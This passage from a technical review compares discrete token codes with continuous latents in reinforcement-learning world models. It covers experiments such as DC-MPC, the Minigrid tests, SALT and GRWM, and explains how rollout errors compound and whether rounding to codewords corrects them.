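DC-MPC generally matched TD-MPC2 across 30 Control Suite tasks, 45 Meta-World tasks and 5 tasks with a simulated human hand. It was clearly better than TD-MPC2 on the most complex bodies, the dog and the humanoid, and both agents beat DreamerV3 overall.

The similar performance of DC-MPC and TD-MPC2 is weak evidence about their latents, because the agents differ in many other ways. Unlike DC-MPC, TD-MPC2 encourages random exploration in its policy, trains its value estimate together with the world model, and predicts rewards by class. Scannell and colleagues also adjusted DC-MPC's exploration noise and one setting of its value learning for particular tasks, while TD-MPC2 used the same settings for every task. TD-MPC2's SimNorm latent also partly resembles a discrete code, so even a clear win for DC-MPC would not have shown that discrete codes beat plain continuous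 vectors.

Scannell and colleagues ran a better test by putting DC-MPC's latent inside TD-MPC2. They replaced SimNorm with the FSQ codes and trained the dynamics model with cross-entropy and sampling. The changed agent did somewhat better than the original on ten Control Suite tasks and about equally well on ten Meta-World tasks. But they also changed the loss weights from 20 for latent prediction and 0.1 each for reward and value prediction to 1 for all three. Some of the modest gain could come from the new weights.

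Replacing DreamerV3's one-hot vectors with FSQ codes left its performance about the same on two easy tasks, and it still failed on the dog and humanoid tasks. Scannell and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which has to reconstruct every detail of the observation, including details that do not affect the task. Adding a decoder to DC-MPC supported this explanation, since it improved performance on none of four tasks and severely reduced it on the two hard ones. However, they weighted all the loss terms equally in that test and acknowledge that reconstruction may need more careful balancing.

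## Small models, rare events and changed environments

Discrete codes might generalise better in several ways. A dynamics model built on them might predict events that are rare in its training data more accurately, or reach the same accuracy with a smaller network. An agent that uses them might recover faster after its environment changes. Meyer and colleagues tested all three in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent turns, steps forward and tries to reach a green square.

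### Thirty-step rollouts in a grid world

The first of the three worlds is an empty room with 64 distinct states. The second, "crossing", has 172 states and a wall with a gap in it. The third, "door key", has 292 states, and the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door. In the last two, the environment replaces one action in ten with a different action chosen at random.

The team trained its VQ-VAE and dynamics model on a million random-walk transitions. For comparison, it also trained dynamics models on the continuous latent vectors of a plain autoencoder and on those of a sparse autoencoder, in which many of the numbers are zero. Each dynamics model had three layers of 64 units, or 32 units in the crossing world.

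Random actions would push a regression model towards predicting the average of several futures. To prevent this, the team gave every model, including the continuous ones, an extra input that takes one of 32 values and selects one of the possible outcomes. Averaging is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

To score a model, the team ran a fixed policy for 10,000 episodes in the real environment and in the model, and compared how often each state occurred at each of 30 steps. The score at each step is the KL divergence between the real and predicted state frequencies. KL divergence measures the gap between two sets of probabilities, and DreamerV2 also uses it in its training loss. A perfect model scores 0. If the agent is equally likely to be in either of two squares and the model puts it in the first in 90 per cent of episodes, the score is 0.51. Outside the empty room, the policies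 differed from the random walks in the training data. In the door-key world, for example, the agent went straight to the goal.

In the empty room, the VQ-VAE and plain autoencoder models were both almost perfect, and the team did not run the sparse autoencoder there. In the crossing world, the continuous models rarely predicted that the agent would get through the gap, and their error grew from about step 14. In the door-key world, their errors began earlier, at the key, and appeared again at the door. An agent moving at random seldom picks up the key or opens the door, and each can happen only once per episode. The discrete model predicted these rare transitions more accurately.

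The team then varied the number of units per layer. Above a certain size, the discrete and continuous models were equally accurate. Below it, the continuous models lost accuracy faster as the layers shrank. The training data therefore held enough examples of the key and the door for a continuous model to learn from, and the small network limited it. In these worlds, the discrete models' advantage on rare events is the same effect as their advantage at small sizes.

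"Small" here refers to units per layer, so two models of the same size can have different numbers of weights. In the crossing world, the one-hot latent has 9,216 numbers and the plain autoencoder's continuous latent has 256. With 32 units in the last hidden layer, the discrete model needs about 295,000 output weights and the continuous model about 8,000. But enlarging the continuous latent to 9,216 numbers did not improve its predictions, so the extra weights alone do not explain the gap between the models.

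### Adapting to new layouts

The adaptation tests used no world model. A policy learned directly from the latents by trial and error while the autoencoder kept training. With a fixed layout, the VQ-VAE agent at first performed worst of the three agents with autoencoders, because the VQ-VAE was slower to learn to reconstruct images. When policy training began only after all the autoencoders had reached about the same loss, the agents with the VQ-VAE and the sparse autoencoder needed a third to a half as many policy updates as the one with the plain autoencoder.

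The team kept this delay and then moved the walls and objects to random positions every 40,000 steps in the crossing world and every 100,000 in the door-key world. The table gives the average reward each agent collected per layout.

| Latent | Crossing | Door key |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with the policy, no autoencoder | 28 | 14 |
| Plain autoencoder | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse continuous autoencoder | 574 | 1,033 |
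| VQ-VAE | 674 | 1,324 |

*Characterizing Discrete Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, reports that the agent with the VQ-VAE beat the one with the plain autoencoder in all ten layouts of both worlds. It also gives the delay as 200,000 steps in one world and 500,000 in the other, which is as long as five layouts last. The comparison therefore hides much of the effect of the VQ-VAE's slow start. Meyer and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps learning for a long time can make up for the slow start.

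The VQ-VAE's reconstruction error also rose much less than the plain autoencoder's after each change. But the new layouts only rearranged the same walls, doors and keys, so the test measures how well the codes work for new arrangements of familiar things. No agent used a dynamics model, so the test does not show whether a discrete world model adapts faster. The sparse continuous latent achieved about two thirds of the VQ-VAE's gain over the plain autoencoder in one world and more than a third in the other, which suggests that part of the benefit does not depend on discrete codes.

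### The same tokens as one-hot vectors and as code vectors

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the VQ-VAE's advantage came from the information in its tokens or from their form. They trained a VQ-VAE with 64 codewords of 64 components each, so that they could give the dynamics model a token as either a one-hot vector or a codeword of the same length. The two forms carry the same information, since each can be computed from the other. After every step of a rollout, they rounded the output of the model that used codewords to the nearest codeword, so both models stayed within the codebook.

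The one-hot model was far more accurate in the crossing and door-key worlds. The code-vector model almost completely failed to predict that the agent would pick up the key. The team concluded that the advantage probably comes from the sparse, binary form of one-hot vectors rather than from their discreteness. In a separate test of the policy agents, they varied the sparsity while keeping the model's size constant, and the best agents used vectors with one non-zero number in eight.

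Another difference between the two models could explain the result. The one-hot model begins with an embedding layer that learns a 64-number vector for each token. Its later layers therefore also receive dense vectors, but these are trained for prediction, whereas the VQ-VAE's codewords are trained to reconstruct images. The experiment doesn't show whether sparsity helped or the codewords were poor inputs for a dynamics model.

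### Why DC-MPC found the opposite

Scannell and colleagues found that DC-MPC, their agent for continuous control, learned nothing when its dynamics model received one-hot vectors but did well with code vectors.

The DC-MPC team attributes its result to the order in continuous data, which its codes keep and one-hot vectors lose. A grid world has less order to preserve, because there is no state between holding a key and not holding it. This difference would explain why the two results disagree, but neither team ran experiments in the other's kind of environment.

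Robot policies give some evidence that distances in the codebook matter. *CAP* (2026) aligns a policy's prediction of action tokens with the codebook. This reduced errors in the decoded actions relative to both baselines for six of eight quantisers, although better token accuracy did not explain the gains. For four of the quantisers, the advantage also held with noise added to the observations. A wrong token seems to do less harm when its codeword is close to the right one. But robot actions are continuous, so this is weak evidence about grid worlds.

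The loss is another possible explanation. In Meyer and colleagues' control, the one-hot model trained with cross-entropy and the code-vector model with squared error. They report that squared error made little difference to their discrete model, but this does not rule the loss out, because squared error affects the two forms differently. It trains a model to predict the average of the possible targets. Suppose three codewords lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the next token is equally likely to be the first or the third. The average code is 1, so rounding gives the second codeword, which never occurs. The average of the one-hot vectors is (0.5, 0, 0.5), the class probabilities, so the one-hot model remains a classifier even with squared error. The extra input that selects an outcome should remove much of this problem, but only if the model learns to use it well.

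The experiments also differ in that Meyer and colleagues changed the input, target and loss together, while Scannell and colleagues changed the input to a model that predicts class probabilities. Meyer and colleagues did not test a model that, like DC-MPC, takes in code vectors and outputs class probabilities, and such a model might have done well in their comparison. DC-MPC also trains its encoder through the dynamics model, whereas Meyer and colleagues froze theirs. One-hot inputs may therefore have failed because the encoder did not train properly, which would not show that one-hot vectors are bad for prediction.

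### Sparse latents without tokens

A later experiment separates sparsity from discreteness. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, start from a theoretical reason why one-hot vectors might suit small networks. Divide the possible states into $N$ cells and represent each state by a one-hot vector $z$ that marks its cell. For a given action $a$, a matrix $P(a)$ of zeros and ones can then move the mark to the next cell:

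$$z_{t+1} = P(a_t)\, z_t$$

The model is linear, however complicated the real dynamics are. If one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, the model's error over that step is at most $(L+1)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from a state to the centre of its cell. But in $d$ dimensions, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many cells, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

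The team therefore trained an encoder to produce sparse vectors instead, with roughly 30 to 65 per cent of their entries non-zero. The non-zero entries can take any positive value, so there is no codebook. The team compared these latents with dense ones on a block-pushing task, using dynamics models that ranged from a single linear layer to a six-layer Transformer. The simplest model failed with both kinds of latent, and the Transformers did about equally well with both. For the models in between, the planning success rate was 11 to 57 percentage points higher with sparse latents.

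The pattern resembles the one in the grid worlds, where the form of the latent mattered only when the network was small for the task, but here it appears without any discrete codes. It does not always hold, since the sparse latent outperformed a second kind of dense latent even with the large Transformer. The main comparisons also include no token model, so they do not show whether discrete codes have any benefit beyond sparsity.

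In another test world, divided into zones with different forces, each sparse latent worked somewhat like a token with extra detail. The pattern of non-zero numbers identified the zone, and their sizes gave the position more accurately. Planning towards random goals succeeded in 84.7 per cent of attempts with sparse latents and 65.3 per cent with dense ones.

### The theory of discrete bottlenecks

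The best-known theoretical case for discrete codes concerns networks made of parts that exchange vectors, such as a network with one node per object. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, cut each exchanged vector of $m$ numbers into $G$ segments and replace each segment with the nearest of $L$ codewords. They then bound the gap between the average loss on $n$ training examples and the expected loss on new ones. With $\alpha$ for the largest possible loss and $\delta$ for the accepted chance that the bound fails, both limits contain this expression:

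$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For discrete vectors, $C$ is $G \ln L$ and the expression is the whole limit. For continuous vectors, $C$ is $m \ln(4\sqrt{nm})$, and the limit has an extra term, $\bar{\varsigma} R/\sqrt{n}$. Here $R$ is the largest length of a vector and $\bar{\varsigma}$ measures how sharply the loss can change with the vector, so the extra term comes from sensitivity to noise. Rounding removes this term, because all vectors that map to the same codeword give the same result.

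The latent of a maze frame has 64 tokens from 256 codewords, so $G \ln L \approx 355$. Before quantisation, the latent has $m = 64 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ numbers, and with 10,000 training examples the continuous $C$ is about 20,000. At $\delta = 0.05$ the discrete limit is $0.13\alpha$. The continuous limit is slightly above $\alpha$ even without the extra term, so it guarantees nothing.

These bounds apply only to the part of the loss that comes from any single combination of codewords (or, in the continuous case, any single small region), and a model's total loss is the sum of many such parts. They assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but successive video frames are not independent, and a changed environment has a different distribution. They also limit only the gap between training and test loss. A codebook with one entry has the lowest bound, even though its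 tokens carry no information.

Liu and colleagues went beyond their theory and tested changed conditions in experiments. One model learned to predict the movements of five objects, and discrete communication improved its predictions when it was tested on scenes with three or two. In tests on eight Atari games from a different starting frame, the discrete version scored higher on all eight. The paper's text reports six significant improvements, but its table shows only five with a p-value below 0.05, and the value for Boxing is 0.69.

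The team chose tasks in which communication between parts matters and can be described in discrete terms, so the results favour the method. Rounding other parts of the networks, such as the inputs or the recurrent state, helped less. World models round the observation, which is closer to those weaker cases. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022), the network learned how tight the bottleneck should be, and adding a continuous option improved results on some tasks.

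Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, prove a newer bound that applies directly to the VQ-VAE. It limits the gap between training and test reconstruction loss, and it depends on the encoder and the latents but not on the decoder. In their test on handwritten digits, adding about 74,000 parameters to the decoder hardly changed the gap. But this theory, too, assumes independent examples from one distribution.

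Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022) address changed inputs in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*. Their network finds the nearest of a set of frozen vectors, called keys, and passes on the trainable vector paired with that key, called its value. Their error bound includes a term for the harm done by the change, which is zero if every changed input keeps its old nearest key. New training data also alters only the values it looks up, so the network forgets less of what it learned before. They confirmed this on image classification with classes introduced one after another, but did not test prediction over time.

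### New combinations of familiar things

Liu and colleagues expected shared discrete symbols to help a network reuse what it has learned in new combinations. A later test on image generators suggests the opposite. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained generators on some combinations of attributes, such as shape, colour and size, then had them generate the combinations left out of training.

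MaskGIT, a masked generator that predicts tokens, often failed on the new combinations, while continuous diffusion models succeeded. Replacing MaskGIT's class probabilities with a mixture of Gaussians over continuous latents improved performance greatly, and then switching to a diffusion loss added a smaller gain. The choice of tokenizer did not explain the failures, because a diffusion model did about equally well on latents from a VQ-VAE and from a continuous autoencoder. However, the continuous models in the main comparisons used the VQ-VAE's latents before they were rounded to the nearest code, so the result does not rule out rounding as a cause.

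Adding a continuous prediction loss to MaskGIT recovered part of the lost ability. Farid and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of distances between token indices. Scannell and colleagues make a similar argument about one-hot vectors. The main tests use generated images with a few controlled attributes, and results were similar on faces, synthetic video and driving scenes. These findings conflict only partly with the grid-world results, because Meyer and colleagues' policies could train on each new layout, while Farid and colleagues' generators had no training on the new combinations.

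### Observations far from every codeword

A quantiser assigns a code to every input, even when none fits well, and the code doesn't indicate how good the fit is. With the four codewords at the corners of the unit square from the earlier example, (5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2) both map to (1, 0), although their squared errors are 16.04 and 0.05 respectively. Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) behaves similarly at the edge of its range. In a channel with five levels, every encoder output above about 0.97 rounds to the top level, so 1 and 50 give the same code.

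When the quantiser maps an unusual observation to an existing codeword, the dynamics model receives the same token as it would for a familiar one. This is useful if the unusual feature does not matter, such as a change in lighting, and Träuble and colleagues' term for the change is then zero. If the feature does matter, the model makes a prediction for the wrong situation, and the token contains no sign of the problem. The distance to the nearest codeword would be such a sign, but the quantiser discards it. A continuous model receives the unusual vector itself, so it keeps the difference, though it may respond badly to an input unlike any in its training data.

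Coverage can also be poor when the environment has not changed. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) describes codewords that are in use but have drifted away from the encoder outputs they should represent. To measure the effect, it divides the mean squared quantisation error by the number of bits the codes actually carry, so that unused codewords do not make a large codebook look efficient.

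The nearest-neighbour tokenizer of Dedieu and colleagues adds a new codeword when an image tile is too far from all existing codewords, so a new object gets its own token instead of being matched to an existing one. But the dynamics model has never trained on that token, so it cannot reliably predict what the object will do until it has learned from examples.

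## Whether rounding to a codeword stops errors from accumulating

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges. A common argument for discrete latents is that they stop errors from compounding. If a prediction lands close to the right codeword, rounding replaces it with that codeword and removes the error. Real models often fail to meet the conditions this argument requires. Continuous models also have other ways to keep errors small.

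### How error grows in a continuous rollout

Let $z_t$ be the encoder's latent for the true observation at step $t$, and $\hat{z}_t$ the latent that the rollout has reached by then. The rollout error is $\delta_t = \hat{z}_t - z_t$. It has two sources. Even from the true latent, the dynamics model would miss the next one by some amount $\varepsilon_t$, its one-step error. The model also starts from the wrong latent, which shifts its output. For small errors,

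$$\delta_t \approx J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $J_t$ is the model's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, derive the exact form, which has one more term for the curvature of the model. That term grows at most with the square of the previous error, provided the Jacobian changes smoothly. Without it, $H$ steps from a correct start give

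$$\delta_H \approx \sum_{j=1}^{H} J_H J_{H-1} \cdots J_{j+1}\,\varepsilon_j$$

An error made at one step passes through the Jacobian of every later step, so earlier errors pass through more Jacobians. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) calls this the familiar compounding-error argument and traces it to work on latent dynamics from 2018 and 2019.

A one-dimensional case shows how much the Jacobian matters. Suppose every step multiplies the old error by the same factor $\lambda$ and adds a new error $e$ in the same direction. Then

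$$\delta_H = e\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots + \lambda^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{\lambda^H - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

Three models have the same one-step error, $e = 0.01$, but multiply the existing error by different factors at each step. After 64 steps, a factor of 1.05 gives an error of about 4.3, more than 400 times the one-step error. A factor of 1 gives 0.64. A factor of 0.95 gives about 0.19, and the error can never exceed 0.2, however long the rollout.

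Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel. They also cannot grow without limit if the model keeps producing latents of a normal size. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore divides the distance between the rollout's latent and the true one by the average distance between the latents of unrelated states. A value of 1 means the rollout is no closer to the truth than a randomly chosen state. The paper compares teacher forcing with an objective that also supervises deeper steps of the rollout. Both models decoded the early steps accurately, and their errors began to differ at the depths that teacher forcing does not supervise.

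### The argument for rounding

Hammer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) argue in *WM-Quant* that a language model can make a considerable internal error and still output the same token, which in effect resets the error to zero. A world model that feeds continuous latents back into itself has no such reset. They offer this contrast as an explanation but don't test it, since they study models with weights stored in few bits, not codebooks, and ran no token model.

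In the one-dimensional case above, with $\lambda = 1.05$ and a new error of 0.01 at each step, suppose the codewords are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the true state is always on one of them. Each prediction misses the true state by 0.01, rounding moves the prediction back to the correct codeword, and the next step starts with no error. After 64 steps the error is still zero, compared with 4.3 without rounding. The sensitivity $\lambda$ has no effect because no error carries over for it to multiply. This works as long as each new error stays below 0.05, half the gap between codewords.

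Most token models choose a codeword by its probability rather than by rounding a vector. Greedy decoding has the same error-correcting effect as rounding, because small errors in the probabilities don't change the output as long as the right token remains the most probable.

When a reset fails, the result is a whole wrong token. A discrete rollout therefore has no gradual drift but occasional jumps. If each token is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the share of rollouts without a single wrong token over $H$ frames of $T$ tokens is $(1-p)^{TH}$. For $p$ = 0.1 per cent and 64 frames:

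| Tokens per frame | Tokens in the rollout | Rollouts with no wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 60% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 36% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 1.7% |
| 256 | 16,384 | fewer than 1 in 10 million |

To keep 36 per cent of rollouts clean, as the 16-token model does, a model with 256 tokens per frame would need an error rate of about 0.006 per cent. This is a reason, besides speed, to prefer short codes such as CompACT's. Errors in real models tend to cluster, so more rollouts would stay clean than the formula predicts for the same average error rate.

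Kermiche (2026), in *The Global Neural World Model*, tested rounding during rollouts. The model's latent is a grid of 15 × 15 cells, and it predicts a probability distribution over the cells. Before each new prediction, a step called grid snapping replaces this distribution with a 1 in the most probable cell and 0 in the others. The data came from a video of one ball moving with fixed momentum. Over 100 steps, the snapped rollout stayed sharp (reported standard deviation 0.016), while continuous baselines blurred (0.066). Kermiche describes snapping as an error-correcting code.

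Those numbers are weak evidence for the claim. Snapping yields a sharp grid whether or not it picks the right cell, so a sharp grid can still have the ball in the wrong place. The paper also doesn't make clear what the standard deviation measures. If it is taken across the 225 cells, a perfectly sharp prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.067, close to the figure for the blurred baseline.

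### Errors larger than the gap between codewords

The reset fails when a prediction falls closer to a neighbouring codeword than to the right one, which happens more often when codewords are closer together. Suppose the model's error in one dimension follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. With codewords 0.2 apart, an error must exceed 0.1 to produce a wrong token, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time. Adding one bit in this dimension doubles the number of codewords and halves the spacing to 0.1. An error of 0.05 is then enough, and the rate of wrong tokens rises about a hundredfold, to 10 per cent. A classifier faces the same limit, because a model that can locate a ball only to within 0.03 cannot reliably tell which of two close codewords is right.

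Fine codebooks reduce distortion, but rounding to the finest ones corrects almost no error. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a planetary model by Vafa and colleagues that cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, one token per bin. The coordinate runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units, so each bin is about 0.014 units wide, and an error of more than about 0.007 moves a prediction from the centre of its bin into the next one. An error of 0.01 therefore remains after rounding as a shift of one bin, and the next step inherits that small shift just as it would inherit a small error in a continuous model.

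DC-MPC gives up the reset altogether when it plans, because it averages its codewords.

### Similar inputs with different tokens

The argument also assumes that the encoder always assigns the same token to the same situation. Every quantiser has boundaries, and near a boundary a tiny change in the picture can change the token. In the earlier example with four codewords at the corners of the unit square, the boundary between (0,0) and (1,0) lies where the first number is 0.5. If an image patch gives an encoder output of (0.51, 0), and camera noise shifts the first number with a standard deviation of 0.01, the patch receives the token for (0,0) about 16 per cent of the time, even though nothing in the scene has moved.

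The encoder does not run during a rollout, so such flips do not arise there directly, but they still harm prediction in two ways. Two nearly identical starting frames can begin their rollouts from different tokens. The training data also contain the flips, so the dynamics model has to treat the patch's token as random, and its error rate on that token cannot fall below 16 per cent, far above the 0.1 per cent in the calculation.

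This problem affects the training targets of *Infinity* (2024), a text-to-image model that builds its tokens from signs, as lookup-free quantisation does. A slight change to a number near zero can flip its sign. With 16 channels, a flip in the highest one changes the index by 32,768 even though the other 15 signs stay the same, and an ordinary classifier treats the new index as an unrelated class. Infinity instead makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each sign, so flips still occur but each one changes only its own channel's target. With a vocabulary of $2^{16}$ codes, this improved FID from 4.49 to 3.83.

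### What one wrong token does to the rest of the rollout

Rare jumps are tolerable if the rollout recovers from them quickly. Suppose 1.6 per cent of correct frames lead to a frame with a wrong token, as in the 16-token example, and a wrong frame recovers with probability $q$ at each step. In the long run, the share of wrong frames is $0.016/(0.016 + q)$, which is about 3 per cent if $q$ is one half and about 60 per cent if $q$ is 1 per cent. The recovery rate in a token model plays much the same role as the factor $\lambda$ in a continuous one, and rounding does not improve it.

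Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which recovery fails. In the game Shooter, a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a white bullseye that moves back and forth across it. The model samples every pixel of the next frame from a patch of the current frame, so its outputs are discrete, as the reset argument requires. One frame does not reveal which way a bullseye is moving, so the model sometimes puts it in the wrong place, though it gets everything else right. The result is a picture that the game never shows and the model was never trained on. The model therefore makes further errors in the next frame, and after a few steps the targets themselves dissolve. It had the lowest one-step error that its design allowed, yet it was nearly useless for planning.

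Token-based image generators have a similar weakness. Some build an image in stages from coarse to fine, with each stage depending on the tokens of the earlier ones. *Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation* (2026) injected patches of noise at the fourth stage of such a model, and the noise persisted and spread through stages five to nine. The experiment shows that a token-based model can carry an error forward and enlarge it, although a patch of noise is a much larger disturbance than a single wrong token, and the stages belong to one image, not to successive moments.

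Under Parisot and colleagues' Pac-Man measure, one broken rule makes the rest of a rollout invalid, even if the model recovers. This suits a game in which a vanished wall changes everything that follows, but it is too strict for an error in a token that encodes the shade of a distant wall.

### Errors that come from sampling

In the reset argument, the program always takes the most probable token. If it samples instead, it can pick a wrong token even when the model ranks the right one first. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 99 per cent at every step. Greedy decoding then makes no errors, but sampling picks a wrong token once in every 100 on average, so almost no sampled rollout of 1,024 tokens is free of errors.

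DreamerV3 mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the distribution for each of its 32 latent variables, so even if the network were certain of all of them, sampling would change at least one in about 27 per cent of steps. DreamerV3 still learned to play a wide range of games, so many of these errors must be harmless there. One likely reason is that a single wrong variable changes only a little of the recurrent state.

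Greedy decoding avoids these errors but creates others wherever more than one future is possible. In Parisot and colleagues' Pac-Man, a greedy model would move the ghosts the same way every time the same position came up. The image model Infinity had a worse FID with nearly greedy decoding (9.97) than with ordinary sampling (4.84). Greedy decoding therefore keeps the reset without adding errors only in a deterministic world. In a random one, the model has to sample, which introduces errors that rounding to a codeword cannot remove.

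### Continuous latents that drift less

The recursion shows that a continuous model can be stabilised without rounding, either by shaping the latent space so that the dynamics become easy to predict or by making the transition less sensitive.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, asked which part of a continuous world model causes drift. They used two mazes and a Minecraft map, all with a fixed layout and no randomness, so each sequence of actions has exactly one correct outcome. They trained one dynamics model on latents from a standard variational autoencoder and another of the same design on three numbers giving the agent's true position and direction. The first model accumulated error quickly, while the second had almost none over long rollouts. Both used continuous values, so continuity alone does not cause drift.

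Xia and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the autoencoder's latent space. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct pixels places similar pictures close together, even when they show different places. A small error in the latent can therefore move the agent between two walls of the same colour at opposite ends of a maze. In rollouts of 10,000 frames, the standard model jumped between such places and often became stuck in front of a single coloured wall.

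Their remedy, GRWM, adds two terms to the autoencoder's loss. One pulls the latents of nearby moments in a recording together. The other pushes the latents of different recordings apart, since the first term alone could be satisfied by giving everything the same latent. The encoder also takes several recent frames as input instead of one. With three different dynamics models, error grew much more slowly over 63 steps when they used GRWM's latents. When a small network read the agent's position and direction from the latents, its squared error fell from 0.082 to 0.031 in the small maze and from 0.137 to 0.081 in Minecraft. GRWM still did much worse than the model with true states, and Xia and colleagues did not test tokens or any world with randomness.

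*SkyJEPA* (2026) compared a continuous latent model of a quadrotor drone with a model that predicts the drone's state directly. For each horizon, it divided the rollout error by the error when the model received real inputs. Over long horizons, the latent model had the lower ratio and added less new error per step. A learned continuous latent can therefore be more stable than physical coordinates, though it can also be less stable.

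Zhang and colleagues changed the transition. Their model, SALT, predicts the next latent with a function that is affine in the current one, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a shift:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = A(c_t)\,\hat{z}_t + B(c_t)$$

The action, encoded as $c_t$, determines both the matrix $A$ and the shift $B$. The Jacobian is then $A(c_t)$ everywhere in the latent space, and the curvature term is zero. An error therefore goes through the same transformation however far the rollout has drifted. Zhang and colleagues prove that only affine functions have this property. They also keep the shared part of the matrix from stretching any vector, but the action-dependent part still can.

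On four visual planning tasks, SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times that of LeWM, a continuous world model with a Transformer for its dynamics. SALT's planning success was still higher on every task, averaging 92.7 per cent against LeWM's 82.7 per cent. On a task of pushing a block to a target, SALT's rollout error was larger than LeWM's for the first four steps and smaller after that. Over 20 steps, SALT's error grew 6.3-fold, compared with 12.8-fold for LeWM.

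The study also measured how much the chain of Jacobians magnified an error over those 20 steps. The magnification rose 4.3-fold for SALT and 8.7-fold for LeWM, or roughly 8 and 11 per cent a step, so errors in SALT still grow, but more slowly. Rollout error doesn't account for all of SALT's gain. The largest gain, 26.7 points, came on a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, where the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon. On that task, failures in which a plan looked good beforehand but bad as soon as the model received the actual result fell from 23.3 per cent of episodes with LeWM to 2.0 per cent with SALT.

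The evidence for SALT is limited because Zhang and colleagues trained one model of each kind per task and varied only the evaluation runs. An affine transition also predicts a single future, so it does not solve the averaging problem in a random world. But the result contradicts the view that a continuous model needs rounding, or very accurate single-step predictions, to be useful over many steps.

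### Discrete and continuous states over nine steps

*Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares discrete and continuous states as the prediction horizon grows, in two text-based simulated worlds. The discrete state is a list of facts written as text, and the continuous one is a set of vectors. In both cases the model has to predict from the state and the action, without the earlier history. The scores below come from a 4-billion-parameter language model and measure how well the predicted facts match the true ones (1 is perfect).

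| World | State | 1 step | 5 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Text | 0.729 | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| TextWorld | Vectors | 0.678 | 0.512 | 0.402 |
| ScienceWorld | Text | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| ScienceWorld | Vectors | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.597 |

In TextWorld the vector state's score fell further than the text state's, as expected from the reset argument. In ScienceWorld neither score fell much, so the gap between them was present from the first step and did not come from accumulated errors. With a smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters, both states scored 0.401 in TextWorld after nine steps. Gao and colleagues also trained the two states differently, using reinforcement learning with several extra rewards for the text and the loss of a variational autoencoder for the vectors. Text states can grow longer when there is more to record, whereas the number of vectors is fixed.

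Gao and colleagues also prove that the error of a model with such states stays bounded if its learned transition shrinks differences between states, which is again the condition $\lambda < 1$. They stress that this shrinking depends on the learned dynamics and that the architecture does not guarantee it. The condition applies to their discrete states too.

### Training on the model's own predictions

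Teacher forcing never shows the model an imperfect history. Several methods do, and they can help discrete and continuous models alike.

Talvitie introduced hallucinated replay in 2014. This method runs the real environment and the model side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the environment's true next state from the model's own sampled state. The model thus learns to recover from its own mistakes. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, this training produced a good policy where ordinary training failed, although the model still could not predict the bullseyes. With fixed bullseyes, which a model can predict perfectly, ordinary training did better.

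The method has two known weaknesses. First, in a random environment, the model's sample can differ from the real outcome without the model being wrong. Talvitie gives the example of a coin that is tossed once and then left alone. Half the time the model's sample and the real coin disagree, so the model is trained to predict, say, heads after tails. In Pac-Man, the same procedure would teach the model that ghosts jump across the board. Second, errors can compound in long training rollouts. If the model's predicted frame has lost a target that the true next frame still contains, training on this pair teaches the model that targets appear out of nowhere. This makes its later predictions worse, and with them its later training examples. In Talvitie's test, a single model improved while training rollouts were short and then got worse as they lengthened. Limiting rollout depth helped, as did training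 a separate model for each step.

Corrupting real histories needs no rollouts, and it largely avoids the problem with random worlds, because most of the true history remains and shows which way things went. For continuous latents, the program adds random noise to the context and keeps the clean next state as the target. If the model $f$ is linear over the range of the noise, the expected loss for input $x$ and target $y$ is

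$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f(x + \sigma\epsilon)\rVert^2 = \lVert y - f(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. Noise in the context therefore penalises sensitivity, the quantity that makes errors grow in the recursion.

Liu and colleagues used simulated planetary orbits for one of the few tests of the argument that rounding resets errors against a stable continuous model. They describe tokens as "a form of 'error correction'", because each prediction must return to a finite vocabulary. Each model saw 50 points of an orbit and generated the next 50. Without added noise, small errors in the continuous model often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Its predictions were best with noise of standard deviation 0.1, for orbits between 0.5 and 2 units in size, and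 stronger noise obscured the signal.

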